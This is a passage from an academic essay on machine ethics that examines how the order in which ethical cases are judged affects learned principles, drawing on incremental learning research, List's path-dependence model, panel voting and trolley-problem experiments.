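In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed building machine ethics from piecemeal decisions like these. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, includes Canavotto's summary of the project, which the philosopher Eric Pacuit had also joined. The report describes the approach as hybrid because its body of norms grows out of particular decisions, as in machine learning, but the reason model determines what follows from them. One possible application is a robot childminder.

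The household table illustrates how such a robot could work. If Jack and Jo went out, the robot would let a ten-year-old with an unfinished dinner stay up and refuse a child with unfinished homework. For an eight-year-old who had done the chores but left some dinner, it could call one of the parents, and that parent's answer and reason would become a new precedent. Unlike GenEth, it would not have to guess in free cases, and it could justify each answer by citing a parent's decision and reason.

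This requires more work from the people, who must give reasons as well as verdicts and state those reasons at the right level of generality. They also need to agree on which factors count and which side each one favours. Otherwise, anyone could escape a precedent by finding a difference and calling it relevant, just as anyone could fit any set of verdicts by adding enough duties.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) use a related part of Horty's work, his default logic, in which a rule of the form "if X, then Y" gives way to a conflicting rule of higher priority. This logic determines what an agent should do once its rules are ranked, and the precedent model explains where the ranking could come from. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit's *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* also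 starts from reasons of different strengths but estimates the weights with machine learning.

WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes a larger, four-year project to acquire norms from decisions. The Vienna fund is supporting it with €594,956 until November 2028. Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis plan to use language models to translate written codes of norms into logical form, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as in case-based legal reasoning. They argue that writing all the norms by hand is impractical, while ordinary machine learning leaves people unsure what the system has learned.

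Nobody seems to have tested the precedent approach on real verdicts, even in the limited way that Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth. The formal results guarantee that new decisions will be consistent with old ones, but they don't show whether parents or ethicists who gave their reasons one case at a time would endorse the decisions those reasons later require.

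## The order of cases when the verdicts are fixed

Jo decided about Emma before Jack decided about Max, and Jo's decision limited what Jack could say. But the order of the cases can matter even when earlier verdicts don't influence later ones. If ethicists would judge each case the same way whenever it came up, a program could still learn different principles from the same verdicts presented in different orders.

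Machine learning researchers call this an order effect. In *A Backtracking strategy for Order-Independent Incremental Learning*, Di Mauro, Esposito and colleagues use Pat Langley's definition, which says that a learner shows an order effect if two or more orders of the same examples lead it to different knowledge structures. For an ethical adviser, it matters more whether the order changes its answers, since two principles with different wording can agree on every case.

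### The fitting principles are the same in every order

The order in which cases are judged does not change which principles fit all the verdicts. A positive verdict rules out every principle that does not cover the case, and a negative verdict rules out every principle that does. Whether a verdict rules out a principle does not depend on the other verdicts, and a later verdict never brings a principle back. If F(c) is the set of principles that agree with the verdict on case c, the fitting principles after n verdicts are F(c₁) ∩ F(c₂) ∩ … ∩ F(cₙ), which is the same set in any order. This assumes that the duties, the scores and the language for writing principles stay the same.

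With two duties, x and y, whose differentials range from −2 to 2, there are 252 possible principles if principles that cover the same cases count as one. Suppose (2, 1) and (−2, 2) are both positive cases. The verdict on (2, 1) leaves 240 principles, and adding the verdict on (−2, 2) leaves 54. In the reverse order, the first verdict leaves 56 and the second leaves the same 54.

Any order effect must therefore come from how the program picks one principle from this set, and it can change the answers only in free cases. Not counting a tie on both duties, there are 12 possible cases in this example. Six are forced and six are free.

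### Two orders, two principles

Suppose a program repairs its principle after each verdict, starting from one clause that covers every case. When a clause covers a negative case, the program raises the clause's bounds by the fewest steps that exclude the negative cases and keep the positive cases the clause already covers. If no clause covers a new positive case, the program adds a clause and raises its bounds in the same way.

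| Order of positive cases | Principle after the first verdict | Principle after the second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), then (−2, 2) | x ≥ −1 | x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1; or y ≥ 0 |
| (−2, 2), then (2, 1) | y ≥ −1 | y ≥ 0 |

In the first order, the program has to exclude (−2, −1). It raises the bound on x because that takes one step, while raising the bound on y would take two. After the second verdict, it also has to exclude (2, −2), so it raises the bound on y to −1. But the clause doesn't cover the new positive case, (−2, 2), because its bound on x is too high. The program adds a second clause, which has to leave x unrestricted and require y to be at least 0.

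In the reverse order, the program first excludes (2, −2) by raising y to −1. It then has to exclude (−2, −1). Raising x would also exclude the positive case (−2, 2), so it raises y to 0, which leaves one clause that fits both verdicts.

The two principles disagree on (1, −1), where the first action is slightly better on x and slightly worse on y. The shorter principle does not cover (1, −1) but covers its reversal, so it prefers the second action. The longer principle covers both and ranks each action above the other. It contradicts itself this way in all six free cases, even when one action is better on both duties, while the shorter principle does so in only two. An ethicist who happened to start with (2, 1) would end up with a much worse adviser despite giving it just as much information.

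### Discarded alternatives

Cornuéjols (1993), in *Getting Order Independence in Incremental Learning*, traces order effects to two causes. The learner may fail to find the best hypothesis among those still available, or it may forget either part of the data or some of the alternatives to its current hypothesis. The repair program in the example forgets alternatives. After the first verdict, "y ≥ 0" also fit, but the program kept only "x ≥ −1" and worked from there.

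Cornuéjols proves that discarding a hypothesis has the same effect as seeing extra, made-up examples. In one example, a learner has seen three pairs of coloured shapes and has three maximally specific descriptions left. Dropping one of them has the same effect as seeing another positive example, a large yellow parallelogram with a small black pentagon. Similarly, when the repair program settles on "x ≥ −1", it acts as if an ethicist had endorsed (2, −2), but the next real verdict is the opposite.

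Discarding hypotheses leaves the final set unchanged only if the made-up examples add no information beyond what the real ones will provide. But the learner has to discard hypotheses before it has seen all the real examples. Cornuéjols therefore concludes that no fixed rule for discarding hypotheses can be safe for every collection of examples.

In a later survey chapter in *Machine Learning*, Cornuéjols (2006) makes the stronger claim that order independence in concept learning is possible only if the learner forgets none of its training data. This is too strong if the learner only has to give the same answers in every order. The careful repair program described earlier stores no cases, but it does this whenever it starts from the same principle and some principle fits all the verdicts. It changes only the answers that a new verdict requires it to change, and those are the same whenever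 the verdict arrives.

Those answers may be bad, though. If the careful program starts with a clause that covers everything, it always ends up with the same answers as the longer principle in the example, including all six contradictions.

### Relearning can depend on the stored sequence

Cornuéjols points out that a learner can retain every case and still produce a result that depends on their order, if its search stops at a hypothesis that is better only than its near neighbours. Discarding the principle and relearning from the whole case base therefore may not remove the effect of order.

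Suppose the program relearns after every verdict but goes through the stored negative cases in sequence, raising a bound whenever the current clause covers one. It takes the fewest steps each time, breaking ties in favor of the option that covers more positive cases. If (2, 1) is stored first, the program excludes (−2, −1) by raising x and then (2, −2) by raising y, and learns the longer principle. If (−2, 2) is stored first, it raises y to −1, after which raising x and raising y again would take equally few steps. It raises y because that covers both positive cases, and learns the shorter principle. GenEth may have the same problem, depending on which bounds it raises first.

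One solution is to consider all the negative cases together. The program can then exclude both in two steps, with either "x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1" or "y ≥ 0". It chooses "y ≥ 0" whatever the order of the cases, because that condition covers more positive cases. But comparing every combination of bounds can take a very long time when there are many duties and verdicts.

A solution that needs less computation is to sort the cases before relearning. Sorting by x and then by y, from lowest to highest, always puts (−2, 2) first and gives the shorter principle. But if the ethicist had listed y as the first duty, the same rule would put (2, 1) first and give the longer one, so the result now depends on the order of the duties instead of the order of the cases. Langley's analysis covers this effect because it includes the attributes that describe an example among the levels at which order effects occur.

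Developers could test how much the order of cases affects the answers by shuffling the case base, relearning several times and comparing the results. If the answer to a case changes, the fixed verdicts don't determine it. An answer that never changes may also be undetermined, because a program can reach the same answer in every order even when the verdicts allow another.

### Restructuring decision trees

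A program can revise a decision tree when it gets a new example and end up with the same tree it would have built by relearning from scratch. ID3, a standard method for building these trees, picks the question that best separates positive from negative examples, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this in each branch. Utgoff's *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (1989) presents ID5R, which takes examples one at a time and always has the tree that ID3 would build from all the examples so far.

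Each branching point in ID5R's tree stores counts of positive and negative examples for every answer to every question that could be used there. If a new example makes a different question the best one, the program moves that question up from lower in the tree and regroups the branches below. It gets most of the new counts by adding old ones, so it rarely has to reexamine the examples, although it keeps them in the tree.

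Utgoff compared ID5R with running ID3 again after every example. One task was a six-bit puzzle in which two bits indicate which of the other four is the answer. The other was to recognise lost positions in a simplified chess endgame. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Method | Additions to the counts | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-bit puzzle | ID5R | 4,319 | 4.1 s |
| | ID3 after every example | 156,210 | 17.1 s |
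| Chess endgame | ID5R | 14,476 | 20.9 s |
| | ID3 after every example | 737,932 | 74.1 s |

When the best question at some point in the tree changes, an older program, ID4, discards everything below that point instead of restructuring it. ID4 needed an average of 3,770 examples to learn the six-bit puzzle, compared with 126 for ID5R. It may never learn some concepts, such as whether an even number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", if the eight combinations keep repeating in the same order. All three questions are equally good at the top of the tree, so small fluctuations keep changing the choice there, and ID4 keeps discarding what it has learned.

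ID5R matches ID3 only if both break ties in the same way. *Decision Tree Induction Based on Efficient Tree Restructuring* (Utgoff, Berkman and Clouse, 1997) describes a successor, ITI, that breaks ties between questions alphabetically by variable name. This is fine for a benchmark but strange for ethics, because autonomy would take precedence over beneficence and nonmaleficence in a tie, and renaming nonmaleficence "avoiding harm" could change the advice. Arithmetic can also reintroduce an order effect, since a computer can get slightly different totals when it does the same calculation in a different order. Utgoff therefore had to round the scores for comparing questions to the nearest 0.00001.

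Order matters again if the program learns only from its mistakes. On the six-bit puzzle, this version of ID5R used only 33 of the 253 examples it saw, and its trees were smaller on average (33.0 nodes instead of 38.9). But the examples a tree gets wrong depend on what it has already learned, so a different order can leave the program with a different set of examples. The same could happen if ethicists added a case to the case base only when the program got it wrong. They should probably record the cases the program gets right too.

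Restructuring would also be useful if ethicists withdrew a verdict. Utgoff and colleagues explain how ITI can subtract an example and revise the tree accordingly. But the method is for trees. A tree of questions about duty differentials can easily break the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action, so the tree may get some forced cases wrong.

### Backtracking

A repair program can also undo its earlier choices. Di Mauro and colleagues modified INTHELEX to do this. For each change to a clause, their version records the old clause, the new one and the example that prompted the change. If it can't widen a clause to cover a new positive example, it undoes the latest change and looks for another that fits all the stored examples. If there isn't one, it undoes earlier changes too. It adds a new clause only if backtracking fails.

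Backtracking would fix the two-duty example. When (−2, 2) arrives second and the clause "x ≥ −1" can't cover it, the program would go back to its first decision and raise y instead of x. It would end up with "y ≥ 0", as in the reverse order.

In *Avoiding Order Effects in Incremental Learning* (2005), the same researchers tested the idea on two artificial problems. In each, the correct rule was a single clause with four conditions, and the program learned from 100 positive and 100 negative random examples. In the first problem, about 83% of randomly generated examples were positive, compared with 9% in the second. The researchers ran both versions of INTHELEX on 100 different orders of each set:

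| Problem | Version | Orders in which it learned the correct clause | Average number of clauses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | 55 | 4.93 | 44.2 s |
| | Backtracking | 100 | 1 | 13.4 s |
| Second | Ordinary | 99 | 5.98 | 19.1 s |
| | Backtracking | 100 | 1 | 2.7 s |

The backtracking version was faster because it didn't accumulate unnecessary clauses and exceptions. On the first problem, it backtracked an average of 2.29 times per run and undid 4.04 changes in total. It found the correct clause after about 20 examples on the first problem and 14 on the second, and never needed more than 37.

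These results don't carry over well to ethical principles. The guarantee that backtracking will find a fitting rule holds only if a single clause can fit all the examples. MedEthEx's verdicts need four clauses, and even the first two driving verdicts need two. With several clauses, the program may have merged cases that belong under different clauses, and undoing the latest change to one clause may not separate them. Di Mauro and colleagues discuss going back and reconsidering all the later examples, or grouping similar examples into new clauses, but leave this problem for future work.

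The experiments also had far more examples than most ethical case bases. In their earlier paper, Di Mauro and colleagues gradually removed examples from a similar problem. The backtracking program always found the correct clause with at least 50 positive and 50 negative examples. It succeeded 78% of the time with 20 of each, 25% of the time with 10 of each, and never with five of each. When there are only a few examples, many rules probably fit them, and backtracking doesn't help choose between those rules.

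The order of cases can therefore affect the final principle even when the program is able to backtrack. Suppose the positive cases are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the program raises x whenever there is a tie. If (1, 2) comes first, the program ends up with the principle "x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1". If (2, 1) comes first, it ends up with "x ≥ 0". It never backtracks because neither order leads to a dead end. Yet in the case (2, −2), the first principle gives no answer and the second ranks the first action higher.

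### Keeping the whole set

The most reliable remedy is to keep every principle that fits the verdicts. In many languages this is impractical, because even the lists of the most specific and most general hypotheses can grow exponentially, as Cornuéjols notes. With lower-bound clauses, though, the program needs to keep only the cautious principle and the boldest one. The main drawback is that the program gives no answer in free cases, which are half of the possible cases in the two-duty example. A program that must always answer can still pick one principle from the set, as long as its choice depends only on the set and not on the order in which the verdicts arrived.

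Cornuéjols argues that order effects can be useful because the sequence of examples can carry information, as it does when a teacher plans a lesson. An ethicist who understood the repair program could present (−2, 2) first to get the better principle. But someone who later reviewed the case base would see only the verdicts, and could not tell that the answer to (1, −1) depended on their order. If the ethicist has a view about (1, −1), it would be better to add a verdict on it.

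## The order of cases when earlier verdicts limit later ones

If each new verdict has to be compatible with the earlier ones, as in the common law, the order of the cases can change the verdicts. If ethicists would give the same verdicts in any order, the order can change a program's answers only in cases that those verdicts don't settle.

Suppose a judge has an inclination about each case, meaning the verdict the judge would give after considering that case alone. Suppose also that there are two duties, and that the judge leans towards the first action in the case (2, −2) and towards the second in (3, −1). No list of clauses with lower bounds can fit both inclinations, because the first action does better on both duties in (3, −1) than in (2, −2).

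| Order | Verdict in (2, −2) | Verdict in (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2), then (3, −1) | First action, by inclination | First action, forced |
| (3, −1), then (2, −2) | Second action, forced | Second action, by inclination |

Both verdicts favor the first action in one order and the second action in the other. Each pair of verdicts fits some principle, so both case bases meet the coverage constraint. Neither case base shows that the judge disagreed with one of the verdicts.

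### List's model

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004) gives a general account of this kind of process. An agent, either a person or a group, considers a set of propositions one at a time. The order in which it considers them is the decision-path. The agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the answer it would give without thinking about the others. Under the "priority-to-the-past" rule, if the propositions accepted so far imply the new one or its negation, the agent accepts whichever is implied. Otherwise it follows its initial disposition.

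In one of List's examples, a man finds each of these claims plausible on its own:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If it does, it is justifiable.
- National service is justifiable.

He reasons validly in either order. If he starts with the first two claims, he has to reject national service and later deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with the two claims about crime, he accepts national service and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide their own plans.

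List calls a process strongly path-dependent if one path leads the agent to accept a proposition and another leads it to accept the negation. It is weakly path-dependent if two paths lead to different sets of accepted propositions, even if those sets don't contradict each other. The judge's two cases show strong path dependence. If the judge had no inclination about (3, −1), the dependence would only be weak, because the judge would pick the first action there if (2, −2) had already come up and would otherwise leave the case undecided.

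List's main theorem is that strong path dependence occurs exactly when the propositions the agent is disposed to accept can't all be true. In that case, one consistent group of these propositions implies some conclusion and another consistent group implies its negation, so which one the agent accepts depends on which group it considers first. If the propositions are consistent, only weak path dependence is possible, and it occurs exactly when they imply something the agent isn't disposed to accept.

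List suggests that deciding by precedent can be understood as a process in which earlier verdicts limit later ones. The law may require courts to honour earlier decisions, just as a government may keep its commitments because it would lose credibility by breaking them. Propositions can also be considered in order of weight, starting with the weightiest, rather than in chronological order.

### A version for judged cases

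The same argument works for cases and principles. Suppose a judge is inclined toward one verdict in each case in a collection. The judge gives that verdict if some available principle fits it together with all the earlier verdicts, and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. Assume that each inclination, taken alone, fits some available principle. Assume also that the two actions in a case never tie on every duty, which ensures that at least one verdict is always possible, whether the principles are lists of clauses or weighted sums.

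If some available principle agrees with all the judge's inclinations, every order of cases gives the same verdicts. The judge follows the first inclination. The same principle fits that verdict and the next inclination, so the judge follows the next inclination too, and so on through the last case.

If no available principle fits all the inclinations, we can remove cases until no principle fits the inclinations that are left, but removing any one more case would let some principle fit the rest. Suppose the judge sees these remaining cases first. The judge can follow every inclination before the last case, because some principle fits any smaller part of the set. No principle fits the whole set, so the judge has to overturn the inclination in the last case. Had a different case come last, the judge would have followed that inclination. The verdicts therefore depend on the order exactly when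 no available principle fits all the inclinations.

The assumption that each inclination can be fitted alone ensures that the conflicting set has at least two cases. Without this assumption, a judge might lean towards an action that is no better than the alternative on any duty. No list of clauses fits that inclination, but the order of cases would not matter to it, because the judge would overturn it in every order.

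When principles are lists of clauses, a fitting principle exists unless two positive cases add up to zero or less on every duty. The smallest conflicting set is therefore always a pair, so a program given all the inclinations can predict whether the order will matter by checking every pair.

With a weighted sum, verdicts can conflict as a group even when no two of them conflict. No weights fit all four verdicts that trained MedEthEx, but if weights can be negative, any three of the verdicts can be fitted. If the ethicists had been bound by both their earlier verdicts and a weighted sum, they would have had to reverse their view of whichever patient came last. If weights can't be negative, the religious refusal and the cancer case conflict on their own. An ethicist who first accepted the religious refusal would then have to accept the cancer patient's refusal of treatment, even though it was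 based on a false belief. One who first challenged the cancer patient's refusal would have to challenge the religious one too.

A more expressive language for principles therefore makes the verdicts less sensitive to order, but only because it leaves more cases free.

### When the judge is a panel

A person could in principle escape strong path dependence by having consistent inclinations, but a group may not escape it even if each member's inclinations are consistent. In an example that List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three members of a government each want to increase spending on a different two of education, health care and defence, so each increase has a majority. None of them wants to raise taxes, but they agree that increasing all three budgets would require it. If the government first rules out higher taxes and then approves more money for education and health care,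 it has to refuse the increase for defence. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and has to raise taxes.

List proves that the order can also matter under voting rules other than majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee that the order won't matter if the group applies the same rule to every proposition, counts its members equally, lets them hold any consistent views and always reaches a decision. List assumes that the propositions include two claims and their conjunction, so three propositions can conflict even though any two of them are compatible, as with "P", "Q" and "not both P and Q".

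A panel of ethicists voting on cases may avoid conflicts like this. Suppose its principles are lists of clauses and each member's inclinations are consistent. If more than half of the panel favours each of two verdicts, at least one member favours both. That member is consistent, so the two verdicts can't clash. Lists of clauses allow only clashes between pairs of verdicts, so some principle fits all the majority verdicts and the order of cases makes no difference. In a tutorial on combining judgments, Grossi makes the general point that majority voting works very well when every minimal conflict involves just two propositions.

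The panel loses this protection if its principle has to be a weighted sum. Imagine three ethicists who each give two of the duties a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1:

| Case | Harm, good, autonomy | Ethicist 1 (2, 2, 1) | Ethicist 2 (2, 1, 2) | Ethicist 3 (1, 2, 2) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −1) | First | First | Second | First |
| B | (−1, 2, −1) | First | Second | First | First |
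| C | (−1, −1, 2) | Second | First | First | First |

Each ethicist is consistent. But the three cases add up to (0, 0, 0), so no weights can favour the first action in all of them. If the panel votes on one case at a time and respects its earlier verdicts, it must go against the majority in whichever case comes last.

A list of clauses could fit all three majority verdicts. But if the cases compared three actions available in the same situation, the list would rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, as the MedEthEx verdicts can. A panel that wanted a coherent ranking would have to deal with order effects again.

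Ethicists can also disagree about how to describe the cases. Stearns (2013), in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, discusses two disputes that the US Supreme Court decided on the same day in 1982. Washington and California had each restricted busing to integrate schools. One majority struck down Washington's law and another upheld California's, although a third majority thought the cases were indistinguishable. Because the decisions came out together, neither was a precedent for the other. According to Stearns, if the cases had been decided separately and the justices had voted sincerely under precedent, both laws would have been struck down if the Washington case had come first and upheld if the California case had.

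This could happen to a panel using lists of clauses if it also votes on the duty scores. Suppose one ethicist would accept two patients' refusals, a second would challenge both, and a third would accept one and challenge the other because only one patient seems irrationally afraid. The first two outvote the third and give the cases identical scores. The panel then has to treat the patients alike, so its vote on the first case also decides the second.

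### Choosing the order

Whoever sets the order of the cases can exploit path dependence. In the example with weights, putting case A last gives the second action in A and the first in B and C, which is exactly what ethicist 3 wanted. Putting B last gives ethicist 2 the desired verdict in every case, and putting C last does the same for ethicist 1. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected propositions, measures the potential for path dependence by the number of outcomes that different orders can produce. In this example there are three, one for each ethicist.

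Even if the panel agrees on the order in advance, a member can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. Suppose the order is A, B, C, and ethicist 3 cares most about C. If everyone votes honestly, the first two verdicts force the panel to choose the second action in C. But if ethicist 3 votes insincerely for the second action in B, that action wins. The earlier verdicts then no longer determine C, and the majority chooses the first action there, as ethicist 3 wanted. List proves that nobody can gain from an insincere vote when the order makes no difference, provided that extra support never hurts a proposition and that members never prefer an outcome further from their own views.

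In court, litigants may try to control the order of cases. Stearns argues that interest groups have an incentive to bring cases in a favourable sequence, and that the rules of standing, which limit who can sue, make this harder, so the order depends more on chance. The legal scholar Jonathan Siegel objects that such rules only throw "a few grains of sand" into the works, because groups can still create suitable cases. A panel of ethicists can more easily prevent anyone from choosing the order to get a particular outcome, because it can draw its cases at random, but the outcome still depends on the order drawn.

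List also considers ways to avoid path dependence. If the panel adopts a view only when it is unanimous, the order doesn't matter, but a single member can block a decision. List's general threshold for ruling out strong path dependence is a supermajority of more than (m − 1)/m of the members, where m is the number of separate questions. With 100 cases, this means more than 99%.

The threshold can be much lower for weighted sums with few duties. With three duties and no negative weights, a standard theorem about convex sets implies that any set of conflicting verdicts includes three or fewer that already conflict. Any three majorities of more than two-thirds share at least one member, and a consistent member can't hold three conflicting views. So a threshold of more than two-thirds is enough for any number of cases, though a panel of three would still have to be unanimous.

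A more appealing solution depends on how the members disagree. Suppose an odd number of ethicists agree on every weight except the one for autonomy, and we line them up by that weight from lowest to highest. In each case, those who favour the first action are all at one end of the line, so the majority always agrees with the ethicist in the middle. Because that ethicist's verdicts are consistent, the majority's are too. List proves a general version of this result. But the members of a panel recruited for its variety of views are less likely to fit on a single line.

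### When inclinations change

List's model holds the initial dispositions fixed. In practice, a judge who sees an earlier verdict may come to agree with it, and experiments have found that people's judgments about a dilemma can depend on which dilemmas they saw before it. The judge in the opening example might reach the same second verdict out of conviction. If a case base stores only verdicts, readers can't tell from it whether a judge had a change of mind or complied reluctantly.

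Judges can also resist a precedent. Stearns admits that justices who find two cases indistinguishable when neither is a precedent might see a difference once one of them binds the other. He argues that the order would still matter, but it would affect the doctrine instead of the outcome, because the court would have to change the doctrine to get the result it wanted. In GenEth, the equivalent would be an ethicist who adds a duty in order to escape an unwelcome verdict. The duties on the list would then partly depend on which cases came first.

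Even the inclination about a single case may depend on order. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to the finding that people choose differently when the same options are described differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but 78% of another group chose the gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

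Gold and List suggest that the first wording makes people think first that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved, while the second makes them think first that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. Whichever thought comes first settles the choice. They point out that this explanation requires both that people have conflicting dispositions and that the two wordings lead them to consider the propositions in different orders. If they are right, the person who writes up the dilemmas for a panel has some of the same power as the person who schedules them.

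### Giving priority to the new judgment

List mentions an alternative, the priority-to-the-present rule, under which the agent follows the disposition on the new proposition and revises earlier decisions to fit. The verdicts still depend on the order of the cases, but they follow the latest inclination instead of the earliest. A judge who decides (2, −2) and then (3, −1) chooses the second action in (3, −1) and has to change the earlier verdict to match. In the reverse order, both verdicts are for the first action.

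When principles are lists of clauses, the judge has to change every earlier verdict that conflicts with the new one. With weighted sums, the judge may have a choice about which to change. For example, a judge who chose the first action in cases A and B, and now wants the first action in C as well, could give up either earlier verdict.

Revisions can also leave a verdict in place after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the judge has decided (2, −2) and then (3, −1), and both verdicts now favour the second action. In the next case, (3, −2), the judge leans towards the first action. The first action does at least as well on both duties in (3, −1), so that verdict must change too. But the verdict on (2, −2) still favours the second action, although the judge never leaned that way and the verdict on (3, −1) that forced the change has been reversed. A program that had stored the judge's original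 inclination could restore it, because nothing in the revised case base rules it out.

We have little reason to think that a judgment is more likely to be right because it came first or last. A clash shows that at least one inclination is mistaken, or that the language of cases and principles can't express a relevant difference, but it doesn't show which. Giving priority to earlier judgments makes more sense when they are also more reliable. List says the rule is most plausible when the order in time matches the order of epistemic or logical priority. Ethicists could arrange this by judging the clearest cases first.

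When many cases are known in advance, it would be better still to collect each person's inclinations separately, before any verdict is binding, and look for clashes. The ethicists could then discuss both sides of each clash on equal terms. For cases that arrive later, the program should record the inclination, the verdict, and whether the verdict was forced. A forced verdict rules out no principle that is consistent with the earlier verdicts, so fifty forced verdicts add no evidence for the first verdict, even though they make the case base look like a consensus.

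## How the order of dilemmas changes people's judgments

In experiments, people often judge a dilemma differently depending on which one they have just considered, even when nobody asks them to be consistent. Their inclinations therefore change, whereas List's model holds them fixed.

Most of the evidence comes from trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the boxcar. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the person.

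### Philosophers and other people

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers are steadier than other people. Everyone rated both actions on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, but some saw Push first and others saw Switch first. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated the two actions the same:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
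|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn both pushing and flipping the switch. People who saw Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch but then didn't accept pushing. The differences between the groups are well within chance. If the 19-point shift among philosophers is accurate, at least 19% of them would have answered differently in the other order, though most may not have been affected. The researchers found similar effects with two other kinds of case, one about a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and one about snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one.

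The philosophers might have answered too quickly, or might never have settled on a view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants saw a version of Push in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. On average, people rated flipping the switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, where 4 means neither good nor bad, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The researchers did not detect a smaller effect among philosophers than among the others.

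Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments against their first reaction and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to rate the two actions the same (39% versus 54%), but the order seemed to affect them just as much.

Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion were not visibly less susceptible to order effects. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the actions the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The ethicists' larger shift could easily be due to chance, and the comparisons between subgroups were less sensitive. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later work has confirmed that order affects philosophers'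 judgments.

Schwitzgebel (2015) replies to two critiques. Regina Rini was puzzled that philosophers would form a new opinion about such familiar cases instead of remembering their old one, and suspects that some never had a stable opinion and that people are reluctant to admit this on a questionnaire. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people can learn something from the first case, so judging the second one differently isn't necessarily a mistake. Schwitzgebel doubts that experts learned much from a brief experiment on trolley problems, which seems right. But ethicists who train a program may judge less familiar cases and could learn more from them.

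Horne and Livengood also doubt that the effect lasts. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks that opinions this easy to change are a poor foundation for a theory. They are also a poor foundation for a case base, because the program stores whatever verdict the ethicist gave that day. A reader of Schwitzgebel's reply also objects that philosophers rarely consider several cases in quick succession, but ethicists training a program might well do so.

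### When the verdict reverses

A shift in someone's rating affects a program only if it changes which action is preferable. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found shifts that large. Fifty people in Göttingen considered five ways of saving three railway workers, each of which would kill one other person. The most acceptable was diverting the train and the least acceptable was pushing someone in front of it, with three intermediate cases that changed the details gradually. Half the participants started at each end. Another 100 students judged only one case each. The ratings show agreement with the action on a scale from 1 to 6:

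| | Pushing | Diverting | Disagreed with diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 1.95 | 4.45 | 15% |
| Started with diverting | 2.16 | 4.08 | 32% |
| Started with pushing | 2.16 | 2.68 | 68% |

Most people who started with diverting the train agreed with it, while most who reached it last disagreed. Opinions of pushing were the same in both orders. Wiegmann and colleagues found this one-way pattern in earlier research too. In one experiment, acceptance of flipping the switch fell from 94% to 78% when the pushing case came first, but acceptance of pushing stayed just under 50% in either order. The pattern has exceptions. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger 2015 study, people judged pushing slightly less harshly when it came after the switch case (5.2 instead of 5.5).

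Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that their effect was unusually strong because each case closely resembled the one before, but they didn't vary the similarity to test this. If they are right, this is a problem for machine ethics, because a natural way to teach a program is to change one feature at a time, which also makes each case resemble the one before.

### Whether principles change too

If order changes people's verdicts, it might also change the general principles they accept. The doctrine of double effect says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard explanation of why flipping the switch might be acceptable when pushing is not. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had participants judge all the cases and then asked them about this doctrine.

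Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch before Push, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. The order of the drunk-driving cases also mattered. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to rate the cases in each pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. For those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

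Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill often consists in finding principles to rationalise judgments they have already made. Jeremy Pierce objected in a comment that finding the principle behind one's judgments can be a legitimate method. GenEth uses this method too. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is the judgments themselves, which depended on the order of the dilemmas, something the philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason.

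The 2015 study did not replicate the effect on the doctrine. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. The 95% confidence interval rules out a 16-point difference like the earlier one under the new conditions. But the new questionnaire left out the drunk-driving cases, put other dilemmas between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. The 70% and 28% figures shouldn't carry much weight until someone reproduces them.

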